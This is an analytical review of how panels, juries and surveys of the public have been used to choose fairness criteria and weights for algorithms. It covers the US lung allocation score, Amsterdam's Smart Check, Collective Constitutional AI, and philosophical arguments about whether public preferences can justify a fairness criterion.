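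When Simson and colleagues asked volunteers which data to use, the second most popular choice was data only from people who identify as White. The researchers suspect that the wording of the question contributed. They did not test whether volunteers understood the decisions, and nobody could ask those who chose this option why, or point out how it would affect everyone else. The researchers suggest letting the public rule options out and developers choose among the rest. This would be safer if members of the public had to hear from those whom an option would harm.

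Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, tested whether ordinary people could act as "community auditors" of public algorithms. They recruited 110 Prolific workers, who each judged up to three of 13 government systems. Participants said how risky a mistake would be, which groups it might harm, and which group developers should focus on. Their average risk rating was 4.33 out of 5 for immigration fraud detection and 3.20 for a system that optimises renewable energy. About 82% named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk, but on average they found only half of those groups. They usually noticed risks to racial minorities and often missed risks linked to age or being a parent.

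These are respectable results for newcomers, though the training may have helped. Participants first saw a worked example by Eric, a fictional social worker concerned about housing and jobs, which may have prompted them to look for social inequality.

Their general opinions were less coherent. Ninety per cent agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but 49.5% agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider those things. At least 39% agreed with both statements. In a discussion, someone would probably have asked them what they meant.

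Jackson and colleagues found no link between demographic traits and risk ratings, and conclude that organisers should focus on helping people deliberate rather than on demographic representation. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because a sample of 110 can easily miss moderate differences, and people who agree that a system is risky may still want different fairness criteria.

### Citizens' juries and assemblies

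In a citizens' jury, a small panel spends several days studying a policy issue, hearing and questioning expert witnesses, discussing the evidence and reaching a conclusion. A citizens' assembly works in much the same way but has more members, whom organisers often choose by lottery.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two five-day juries held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each had 18 members, recruited mainly through a job website and selected to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and prior views on automation. Three independent overseers checked the materials for bias. The jurors considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. After discussing each scenario in small groups, they voted anonymously.

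| Scenario | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Some jurors gave fairness as a reason for valuing explanations, which help people find and correct a system's biases, although the jurors were not choosing a fairness criterion. In medicine, most thought an accurate diagnosis or match was more important than an explanation. The setting had a large effect, as it did in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues.

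The two juries had the same materials, witnesses and facilitators, and they mostly agreed, except on recruitment. Manchester's votes split equally among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle one. Either the groups differed to begin with or their discussions took different courses. An organiser who had held only the Coventry jury would have reported a clear majority for the compromise, so a single jury is an unreliable guide to what an informed public would decide.

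Juries can still broaden what people consider. *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations* found that both online and in-person jurors considered how their recommendations would affect society and different groups, not just themselves. One online juror worried that AI might give results that left out part of the population.

### A thousand people writing rules for a chatbot

The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried to include many more people. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), they asked 1,002 US adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements, which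 the organisers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests they considered irrelevant.

Software then sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. The organisers accepted statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles. The lowest accepted score was 0.723, so they would have rejected the example statement. If the first group made up 65% of participants, that would have been a statement with 79% support overall.

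*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This objection is only partly fair, because no statement could pass unless at least 72% of each group agreed. But the groups reflect how people voted, not who would bear the consequences, so a small minority spread across both groups, such as people with a particular disability, could be outvoted on every statement without lowering the statements' scores much.

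The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public's principles emphasized impartiality and accessibility for disabled people more. The model trained on them showed less bias in all nine categories, such as disability, of a test for social stereotypes, and the two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics. Nobody measured directly how closely the model followed its principles, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also notes. The exercise also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, while anyone choosing between equalized odds and predictive parity has to resolve such a conflict.

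### Would a survey have given the same answer?

To find out what discussion adds, researchers could split one random sample into three groups and ask them all the same fairness question. One group would simply answer it, the second would read background information first, and the third would get the same information and discuss it before answering. None of the studies above did this. Luo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had explicitly studied how stakeholders negotiate agreement on a fairness metric, let alone compared the result with a survey.

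The nearest evidence compares the same people's judgements at different stages. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) describes Street Review, a project on inclusive public space in which people judged the same material individually and, after discussion, in small groups. The groups sometimes reinterpreted the criteria, noticed different visual details or revised earlier ratings, so their judgements were not averages of the individual ones. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* likewise found that jurors' questionnaire answers changed over the course of a jury.

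Discussion can change answers, but these comparisons cannot separate its effect from that of new information or more time to think, and they do not show that the later answer is better. It's reasonable to trust a changed answer more when the person has corrected a misunderstanding, and less when they have given in to a confident speaker. Recording people's reasons for changing their answers helps distinguish these cases.

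Participants' satisfaction is a poor test of a discussion's quality. In *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), 76% of participants said that decisions in like-minded groups reflected their preferences, compared with 55% in mixed groups. A lender could get satisfied panels by separating applicants from bank staff, but it would still have to reconcile the panels' conclusions.

### Who sets the agenda and who gives up the time

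Organisers have more influence over a discussion than over a short survey, because they choose the witnesses and examples as well as the question. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research* reports that some jurors perceived bias even after independent overseers requested changes to the presentations. The impartial witnesses worked in the field that would use the data, and few other people knew enough to explain it. A panel on credit scoring would have the same difficulty if most of its witnesses built credit models.

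Like a fixed list of options, a jury's question can exclude the most important objection. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* describes a 2023 Australian jury that considered under what circumstances, "if any", the health system should use AI to detect or diagnose disease, which allowed jurors to reject such use. By contrast, the government chose the agenda for a South Korean jury on dental insurance, and *Public Preferences in Resource Allocation for Insurance Coverage of Dental Implant Service* criticises the questions as too technical for a judgement about values.

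Direct involvement also takes time. The UK jurors each received £500 plus £25 in expenses, a total of £18,900 for 36 people, not counting staff and witnesses. Even with payment, a five-day jury excludes many people who cannot leave a job or a child for a week. Luo and colleagues paid £20 for two one-hour sessions, and Simson and colleagues' volunteers received nothing.

The burden of taking part is heaviest for the people whose involvement matters most. A refused applicant who joins a lender's panel may lose wages and have to describe money troubles to strangers, some of whom work for the lender. If few applicants from a minority take part, the same ones may have to serve repeatedly and speak for everyone in that minority. Simson and colleagues say that adequate pay is especially important for vulnerable people. A lender should also cover travel and childcare, and let applicants meet separately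 before they meet its staff.

Simson and colleagues also suggest first holding detailed sessions with a few people to identify the important decisions and options, then surveying a larger panel about them. For the lender, a few well-paid groups of applicants could question the use of the model, rewrite confusing explanations and propose rules such as Team 1's complaints procedure. A survey of a probability sample of all applicants could then estimate how many support each proposal, without asking thousands of people to give a week of their time.

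## What happened when panels helped set the rules of real systems?

Most of the panels described so far judged invented cases or past decisions, and nobody had to act on their answers. The organisers of the US system for allocating donated organs, however, asked people to weigh competing goals, used the answers to help design a scoring formula, and published records of nearly every step. The formula for lungs has ranked real patients since March 2023. It is a published formula, not a machine-learning system, although two of its inputs are statistical predictions of how long a patient will survive.

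### Turning priorities into points

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for allocating organs, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. The old lung policy sorted candidates into 36 classes by traits such as blood type and distance from the donor, and compared individuals only within a class. Miller and Alcorn point out that a very urgent patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could therefore rank below a much less urgent one at 249 (*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, 2021).

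The new policy gives every candidate a score out of 100:

score = sum over all factors of (weight × rating)

The rating, from 0 to 100%, measures how strongly a factor applies to a patient, and the weight is the most points that factor can earn. If urgency has a weight of 25, a patient with an urgency rating of 75.6% gets 18.9 points for it. The OPTN's lung committee drew the ratings largely from clinical data. It could not use data to determine how much urgency should count relative to other factors, such as the distance a lung must travel, so the OPTN asked people.

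### The analytic hierarchy process

The exercise used the analytic hierarchy process, a method developed by Thomas Saaty that turns comparisons between pairs of goals into weights. Participants see two goals at a time, choose the more important one, and rate how much more important it is, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). Suppose someone considers survival after a transplant twice as important as urgency and four times as important as efficient placement, and urgency three times as important as efficient placement. Each cell below shows the importance of the row's goal divided by the importance of the column's goal.

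| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency | Row average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Survival | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Efficiency | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

The average here is the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product for three numbers. Dividing each row's average by the total, 3.58, gives the weights.

The answers in this example are slightly inconsistent. If survival matters twice as much as urgency, and urgency three times as much as efficiency, then survival should matter six times as much as efficiency, but the participant said four. The final weights give a ratio of 4.6. The method can handle small contradictions like this one, and large ones help identify careless answers.

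A more serious weakness is that the method turns words into ratios. The scale labels a 5 as a "strong" preference, so a person who strongly prefers one of two goals gives it 83% of the weight, perhaps without meaning to. People also need to know what range a goal covers. A revealed preference analysis estimated the old policy's implicit weights from past rankings and put distance at 81%. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, explains that this figure compares a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, the weight would be far lower, though still the largest. In the later kidney exercise, organisers rewrote the description of "a very nearby candidate" four days after the exercise opened, to make clear that the alternative was a very long flight away.

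### Who took part

The lung exercise had 196 participants, of whom 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients or their relatives. Most of the patient group had already received a transplant or were related to someone who had, so people still waiting for lungs, whom the score would rank, were a minority even within that group. Participants took an average of eight minutes to make 16 comparisons, or 30 seconds each.

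The kidney exercise drew 431 people. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports their backgrounds as percentages, which add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| Group | Share of participants | Share of the result with equal group weights |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 65% | 17% |
| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 11% | 17% |
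| Patients | 10% | 17% |
| Staff of organ procurement organisations | 8% | 17% |
| Tissue-matching laboratory professionals | 6% | 17% |
| General public or other | 1% | 17% |

Alcorn and Larkin both warned that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey" and that the raw results leaned towards hospital professionals. Both also showed the results with the six groups weighted equally, which Larkin called "population-adjusted".

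The label "population-adjusted" is misleading, because the adjustment does not match the panel to any population. It gives six groups equal weight, and four of them are professionals, who keep two-thirds of the total. About four members of the public share a sixth, so each counts as much as roughly 65 hospital professionals. In the lung exercise, equal weighting reduced the patients' share from 31% to 17%. There are good reasons to give groups equal weight, but readers who see the label will probably assume that the figures estimate what Americans, or at least kidney patients, think.

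### Urgency or survival?

The groups disagreed most over whether lungs should go to the patients most likely to die without them or to those likely to live longest with them. The existing lung score gave urgency 67% of the weight and survival after transplant 33%. Transplant hospital professionals gave urgency 56%, and the general public gave it 36%. The public's figure comes from few people, because the public was one of four groups that together made up the 25% of participants who were neither patients nor hospital professionals. The averages also don't show the disagreement within groups, as some patients and some hospital professionals gave extreme answers in each direction.

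The lung committee compared the two options in simulations. These figures are for an efficiency weight of 10%.

| Policy | Deaths on the waiting list | Died within two years of transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 435 | 23.4% |
| Urgency counts twice as much as survival | 231 | 23.7% |
| Urgency and survival count equally | 260 | 23.4% |

Both options greatly reduced deaths on the waiting list, but counting urgency double prevented 29 more of them. At the committee's June meeting, several members preferred that option, partly because survival after a transplant is hard to predict (OPTN, 2021). The chair favoured equal weights, citing better long-term outcomes and the "fair innings" argument, which gives priority to people who have not yet had a normal lifespan. The committee also had information about the community's interest in survival. It chose equal weights and voted 13 to 0 to put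 the whole proposal out for public comment.

The table below shows each weight from the old policy to the present. "Biology" covers blood type, height and antibodies that make a patient hard to match.

| Factor | Old policy | Committee's own answers | Community, groups equal | Adopted | After the 2025 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
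| Age (under 18) | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Biology | 5% | 10% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Past living donor | none | 9% | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The committee's answers add up to only 91%, so at least one of the figures in Alcorn's report is probably a misprint. The old policy's 4% for age favoured adults over children when the donor was an adult.

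In the exercise, the committee had weighted urgency nearly three times as heavily as survival. It later chose equal weights, a position between those of the hospital professionals and the public. The exercise may have caused the change, but Miller and Alcorn also report that equal weights of 25% gave the best combined survival in the simulations. Because the exercise and the simulations both supported the change, nobody can say how much the panel's view mattered by itself.

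Participants' written comments had a more visible effect. The exercise defined survival as living for one year after the transplant, and some participants objected that this was too short. The committee switched to five years, partly for that reason. The change was sensible, but it means the 36 to 64 split describes views about a measure the final score does not use.

For other factors, the committee started from the community's answer and used simulations to choose the weight. Raising the weight for children above 20% hardly increased their chance of a transplant, so the committee stopped at 20%. For blood type, it looked for the weight that would best even out transplant rates and deaths between types, a goal close to demographic parity, and found that this was about 5%. Above 10%, patients with types A and AB risked becoming worse off than the others. The committee openly rejected the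 community's weight for past living donors, because such patients very rarely need lungs and the extra points would have had to come from another factor.

Miller and Alcorn described the community's views less carefully in the briefing they prepared for the OPTN's Board of Directors. They wrote that the community wanted urgency and survival each to make up about a quarter of the score, but the equally weighted results in Alcorn's report are 18% and 19%. They also put the community's weight for biology at approximately 40%, compared with 18% in Alcorn's table. Board members who read only the briefing could have thought the adopted weights for urgency and survival matched the exercise more closely than they did.

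### When the Board overruled the committee

A ranking affects patients only if staff follow it. In October 2025, HRSA linked the new lung policy to a rise in "allocation out of sequence", in which the organisation placing an organ skips people near the top of the list. About 15% of lungs were allocated this way in 2024. HRSA wanted to give placement efficiency more weight so that the top of the list would involve fewer and closer hospitals, giving staff less reason to skip anyone.

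A small change in weight can reverse a ranking. Suppose two patients differ only in urgency and distance, and their ratings stay the same.

| | Patient P: more urgent, farther away | Patient Q: less urgent, closer |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency rating | 70% | 50% |
| Efficiency rating | 40% | 85% |
| Points with weights of 25 and 10 | 17.5 + 4.0 = 21.5 | 12.5 + 8.5 = 21.0 |
| Points with weights of 23.6 and 15 | 16.5 + 6.0 = 22.5 | 11.8 + 12.8 = 24.6 |

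The lung committee considered the change on 17 November. In simulations of the option with a 15% weight, lungs travelled about 100 nautical miles less and deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, though within the margin of error, according to the OPTN (2025) meeting summary. The shortest patients, who already receive fewer transplants and are disproportionately women, risked being put at a slightly greater disadvantage. Members also noted that out-of-sequence placements had fallen in recent months without a policy change. A patient representative warned that the effects were uncertain and asked for a monitoring period.

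All 12 voters chose to leave the weight alone while the committee watched the trend. The vice chair then asked members to choose a fallback in case the Board insisted on acting. Nine chose the 15% option, and three abstained.

Three days later, the Board adopted the fallback as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2. The OPTN (2025) summary of the Board meeting gives the count for the fallback but describes the committee's unanimous recommendation only as "discomfort". The committee probably limited the harm by naming a second choice, since deaths rose in the simulations when the weight exceeded 15%. Naming one also gave the Board an option to present as the committee's own. Neither summary mentions the 2020 exercise, in which participants ranked placement efficiency last.

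The OPTN (2026) executive committee later described the change as a response to an HRSA directive. The public could not comment before the vote. In a letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) was still asking when a comment period would begin and when the new weights would apply. The new weights took effect in May 2026, according to the foundation. Later comments on HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* included objections from patients and from the University of Minnesota's lung transplant programme, which was worried about patients who are hard to match. The emergency rule lasts 12 months, so it should lapse in May 2027 unless the Board adopts or replaces it.

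### The kidney score that has not arrived

Participants in the kidney exercise ranked medical urgency first and placement efficiency last. Patients counted as medically urgent if they could no longer have dialysis. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) reports that the kidney and pancreas committees used the results to set a first group of weights for simulation in spring 2022. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then searched for weights that best balanced the kidney committee's goals. In September 2023, the Board told the committee to pursue further goals, including fewer discarded kidneys and fewer placements out of sequence, neither of which the participants had weighed.

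The proposed score also became harder to connect to participants' answers because of "donor modifiers", which change how much a factor counts depending on the donor (OPTN, 2025). In June 2025, for example, the OPTN kidney committee was considering removing the priority for children and past living donors for kidneys that are likely to fail sooner. That makes clinical sense, since such kidneys rarely suit these patients, but no single weight in the exercise corresponds to a priority that depends on the donor.

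The following month, HRSA stopped the work. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) says the OPTN would pause all new policy of this kind until it had made meaningful progress on out-of-sequence placements. At the OPTN (2025) Board's July meeting, many members opposed the pause, and one asked why HRSA had told the Board about it instead of consulting it. HRSA replied that the end of the pause would depend on progress, not a date. In August it assured the OPTN (2025) patient affairs committee that a pause did not mean the system would never be introduced. In November 2025, more than three years after 431 people gave their priorities, Board members were still discussing how to end the pause, and no one had received a kidney under the new score.

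### Letting models vote for their makers

In the organ exercises, people gave weights and a committee interpreted them. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried to give participants more direct control. Over a year, they worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that need it. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation. Sending food to the neediest recipients may be fairer, but it can mean longer drives for volunteers.

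Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a computer model of how they would choose who receives a donation. For every new donation, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one, and a last place none.

| Recipient | Ranking by three models | Ranking by two models | Points |
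|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby pantry | 1st | 3rd | 6 |
| School | 2nd | 1st | 7 |
| Distant shelter | 3rd | 2nd | 2 |

The school wins, although three of the five models rank the pantry higher. Under the Borda rule, an option that most people find acceptable often beats one that a bare majority prefers. Staff see the recommendations with an explanation and make the final decision.

Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs, and they trusted the combined algorithm and considered it fair. In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equally than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how managers had been making decisions. But because the test used old records, it could not measure how recipients would react to losing real donations. Lee and colleagues also caution that the way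 people build their models may influence the beliefs they express, as can happen with fairness questionnaires.

The design suits recurring decisions, because participants' views affect each decision and not just a rule that a committee later adjusts. A lender could use it to rank borderline applications. It would be less suitable for choosing a fairness criterion, since individually reasonable decisions can still produce very unequal error rates between groups.

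### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam consulted people about Smart Check, a machine-learning system that it tested on real welfare applicants. The system was meant to identify applications that deserved closer investigation. A 2025 joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw describes how the city tried to make it fair. Officials wanted different groups to face wrongful investigation at similar rates, which amounts to equal false positive rates if a flag for investigation counts as a positive prediction.

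An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. Developers reweighted the training data to reduce the gap, and the city began a live trial in 2023. The nationality bias then reversed, and the model was also more likely to wrongly flag women. The city abandoned the system.

Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that represents benefit claimants, opposed Smart Check itself, so careful work on one fairness criterion did not address its objection. The city listened to the council but ran the trial anyway. Smart Check ended because the trial's results were poor, after real applicants had already been exposed to the risk.

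### Who could stop the system?

The cases differ less in whom the organisers consulted than in what an objection could achieve.

| Case | People consulted | Who decided | Effect of objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung score, 2021 | 196 volunteers, then public commenters | OPTN Board, on the committee's proposal | Helped change the survival measure |
| Lung change, 2025 | Lung committee first, public after the vote | OPTN Board, under pressure from HRSA | Did not prevent the change |
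| Kidney score | 431 volunteers | Nobody yet | Board members' objections did not prevent HRSA's pause |
| WeBuildAI | Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff | Participants' models recommended, staff decided | Each model could be outvoted |
| Smart Check | Council representing claimants, among others | City government | Did not prevent the live trial |

None of these panels had a veto, and people outside a formal panel have sometimes had more power. Lee and colleagues cite software for scheduling school start times in Boston. Its designers intended it to reduce racial disparities, but it overlooked other things that mattered to the people affected, and the city dropped it after they protested. Protest can succeed where consultation fails, but it favours people who are organised and have time, and it usually comes after most of the money has been spent.

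A smaller reform would be to require decision-makers to explain why they depart from a panel's recommendation. In their comments on the lung change, the organ procurement organisations LifeLink of Georgia and LifeLink of Puerto Rico accepted that the Board had the final say. They asked that, when the Board departed from the committee's recommendation, it acknowledge the recommendation and give its reasons. Miller and Alcorn had done this in 2021 for past living donors, so anyone who disagreed could at least dispute the reasoning. A lender could commit to doing the same before it convenes a panel, and publish the panel's answer alongside its own decision.

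## Can a panel's preferences justify a fairness criterion?

A lender that publishes its panel's answer still has to explain why applicants should accept it. The simplest explanation is a short argument, in which C stands for any fairness criterion:

1. People judge C to be fair.
2. A system should follow the fairness judgements of the people it affects.
3. So the system should use C.

### What a perfect sample would leave unsolved

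With a convenience panel, the argument fails even without a moral objection, because premise 1 describes the people who answered, premise 2 concerns the people affected, and no premise links the two groups. The lender must also assume that its applicants judge as the panel does. The evidence for that assumption is weakest on closely divided questions, such as how much accuracy to give up for equality.

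Suppose the lender instead asks every applicant. All of them understand the question and answer honestly, and 70% choose C. The lender now knows what its applicants think, but as the philosopher David Hume pointed out, statements about what is the case do not, by themselves, establish what ought to be. Premise 2 has to connect the two. No survey can prove that premise, because asking applicants whether systems should follow people's judgements would only give the lender another fact about opinion.

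If 70% of a panel prefers fairness criterion C, the other 30% also need a reason to accept it. The majority's preference may not be enough for someone who is denied a loan because of C.

Even the 70% may not get what they wanted. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous" relationship with what happens to people. A lender could satisfy equalized odds and then charge group B higher interest. Applicants who chose equalized odds because they wanted equal treatment would have good reason to complain.

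Whether a panel's preferences can justify a fairness criterion depends on why a system should follow people's judgements. The main reasons are that people know their own situation, that they deserve a say in rules imposed on them, and that a fair procedure can settle disagreements that people cannot resolve by argument.

### The argument from knowledge

An applicant knows whether a refusal means a delayed holiday or a lost home. They may also know that they had three addresses in two years because a landlord sold the property, although this looks like instability in the data. Jakesch and colleagues drew on standpoint theory, which holds that people's social position affects what they notice. On this theory, members of a uniform group tend to assume everyone shares their views, and people from underrepresented groups can help expose this mistake.

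This is a strong reason to listen to applicants but a weak reason to count their votes. If one applicant shows that the lender's records misreport debts after a divorce, the lender should correct the records even if nobody else mentions the error. Knowing how much harm a refusal does is also not enough to decide how many extra defaults a lender should accept to prevent one. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that opinion research can inform ethical decisions but cannot replace ethical reasoning.

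### The argument from respect

A decision-maker can wrong people by imposing even a good rule on them without hearing them. Wong points out in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that different criteria serve different people. Judges want a high-risk label to be correct, while defendants want protection from false alarms. Whoever chooses a criterion therefore puts some people at risk for the benefit of others, and some moral philosophers consider this wrong, other things being equal, unless the people put at risk consent. Wong mentions consent only as an illustration, sensibly, since requiring everyone's consent would let a single applicant block any model. Wong concludes that the people affected should have a say, directly or through representatives.

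*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) defends giving stakeholders a say even where it does not improve the results. It relies on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when others can determine the conditions of their actions and they have no comparable power in return. A lender that decides alone how to score applicants dominates them in this sense, however accurate the scores are. To avoid this, the lender must consider applicants' views on their merits and let those views affect its decision.

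Wielinga and Buijsman cite psychological research in which people were more satisfied with a decision when they thought the process was fair, whether or not the decision favoured them. In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, groups could discuss and change an algorithm's division of goods. About 80% of the groups changed nothing, but having the option made participants consider the result fairer. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may simply have discovered that no better division was available.

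More seriously, the experiment measured whether people felt fairly treated. Using it to show that they were fairly treated again mistakes opinion for justification. A cynical lender could even use the result as a reason to hold discussions that change nothing. Young's argument about power is the sounder basis for giving people a say, because it does not depend on how satisfied they feel.

### The argument from procedure

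Reasonable people may still disagree about equalized odds and predictive parity after hearing every argument. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, not to identify the "true" ones. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that two common goals for AI, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little weight to the need to justify a system to the people it affects. According to a talk summary published by the University of Oxford, Gabriel proposes taking principles from fair processes instead.

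*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) uses a bank loan to show why neither the lender nor the applicant can simply apply their own standards. Suppose the bank refuses the loan and explains how its model works. If the bank judges whether the explanation is good enough, the review is a formality, but if the applicant does, someone who rejects all statistical prediction can veto even the most careful model.

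Binns's answer is public reason, the principle that rules must rest on grounds that all reasonable members of a society can accept. This limits what applicants can demand as well as what banks can do. Suppose landlords have long favoured tenants of one religion, and a new scoring system removes that advantage. The loss alone does not give those tenants a valid complaint, because not everyone could accept religion as a reason for better housing.

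Wong develops a practical version from Norman Daniels and James Sabin's work on health care, where no system can pay for every treatment that patients reasonably want. It has four conditions:

- **Publicity.** The decision-maker publishes its choice and its reasons. Wong adds that it must explain in plain language whom the choice helps and harms.
- **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that people looking for mutually acceptable terms could recognise as relevant.
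- **Revision and appeals.** People can challenge the choice, and the decision-maker can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- **Regulation.** Public regulation makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

A survey alone does not justify a fairness criterion. Wong criticises the proposal by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues to build models from crowd votes on which information is fair to use, because the voters never exchange reasons. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) similarly argue that where people reasonably disagree, crowdsourcing in general provides neither enough evidence that an answer is right nor the political legitimacy to impose it.

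The argument from procedure therefore supports a different premise from the lender's original one, namely that a system should follow the outcome of a fair procedure. People's judgements are only part of what goes into that procedure.

Much then depends on what "reasonable" means. Wong reports the criticism that Daniels and Sabin never properly define the "fair-minded" people whose acceptance matters. Wong is drawn to the philosopher Badano's replacement, which has decision-makers look for the option most acceptable to those who find it least acceptable. The lender would then focus less on vote totals and more on individuals with serious complaints, such as someone in group B who would have repaid but got no loan. This does not settle whether that person's complaint is stronger than the complaint of a borrower who took on a ruinous debt under a looser rule.

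### When people are wrong about fairness

Large numbers of people can sincerely approve of an unjust rule. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) takes its examples from the Moral Machine website, where visitors tended to spare people of high social status over people of low status, and people of healthy weight over overweight people. The site did not ask about ethnicity, but smaller studies of similar dilemmas have found that some people discriminate by race or class. Better sampling would not remove such preferences if they are widespread.

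The victims of an injustice may come to accept it. Philosophers call preferences formed in this way adaptive preferences, and Jon Elster compared them to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. Someone whose relatives have all been refused loans may consider a low approval rate normal and therefore fair. Wielinga and Buijsman describe two ways this could happen. Dismissive treatment by authorities can lower people's self-respect, and a dominant group's outlook can become so widespread that people take it to be neutral. Even a perfectly representative sample would include the resulting judgements, so better sampling cannot correct them.

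Adaptation is a reason to treat people's answers with care, but overruling them because of it is dangerous. An organiser who discounts people's answers because they have suffered injustice silences them again, and nobody can identify an adapted preference from the answer alone. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, people who had experienced discrimination were no more likely to put fairness first. Adaptation might explain this, but they may simply have disagreed with the researchers' expectations. A better response is to show applicants how the lender treats comparable people, let them discuss it with others in the same position, and ask again. The later answers deserve more weight if they differ from the first, but if they stay the same, the organiser has no good grounds for substituting its own.

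Consulting only experts does not prevent error either. Savulescu and colleagues note that the wording of a dilemma can influence philosophers' intuitions as well as other people's, and that moral theories rest at least partly on them. Ignoring the public would also risk "the tyranny of the unusual few".

### Testing public judgements against principles

Savulescu and colleagues propose a middle course, which they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. It adapts a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which a person adjusts moral principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. The collective version starts with the public's judgements and works roughly as follows:

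1. Researchers collect judgements and discard unreliable ones. They check that the sample is representative, that people understood the question and had time to think, and that the answers do not depend on wording or order. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do.
2. Small groups of citizens discuss the issue, where this is feasible, to clarify the values behind the answers.
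3. Policymakers, advised by experts and members of the public, compare the remaining judgements with the leading moral theories and with accepted principles.
4. They reject judgements that all or most reasonable theories oppose, however popular, and give more weight to those that several theories support. The resulting policy then goes through the democratic process.

The Moral Machine shows how this filter works. Visitors preferred to spare women over men. Utilitarianism, which aims for the most well-being overall, does not support this preference unless sex affects how much well-being is at stake. The preference also conflicts with contractualism, which bases moral principles on what people would choose if they did not know who they would be, and with the Kantian view that everyone has equal dignity, so the filter excludes it. Utilitarianism and contractualism both support the preference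 for saving more lives, which makes it a much better candidate for policy.

The first step is harder than Savulescu and colleagues suggest. They accept the Moral Machine's self-selected visitors as a reasonable guide to global opinion, partly because there were so many of them and partly because their answers varied little with age, gender, education, income, politics or religion. But we can't infer what people who never visited the website think from agreement between young and old volunteers.

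In the lender's case, the method would exclude most existing surveys at this stage, including Srivastava and colleagues' survey, whose participants favoured demographic parity. Suppose a better survey confirmed that result. Someone who thinks past injustice should not limit people's access to credit could support demographic parity, but it could be opposed by someone who thinks equally reliable borrowers deserve equal treatment, or by a utilitarian worried about people who receive loans they cannot repay. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready procedure for handling a judgement that some theories support and others reject, although they suggest giving more weight to theories that reflect the public's views.

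The method is therefore better at removing bad options than at choosing between defensible ones. It also gives the people who select and interpret the theories a lot of discretion. Still, it improves on a bare vote because decision-makers must explain why they followed one popular judgement and rejected another. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compare it with referendums, which they say often produce coarse results that miss the reasoning behind people's preferences.

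### What discrimination law rules out

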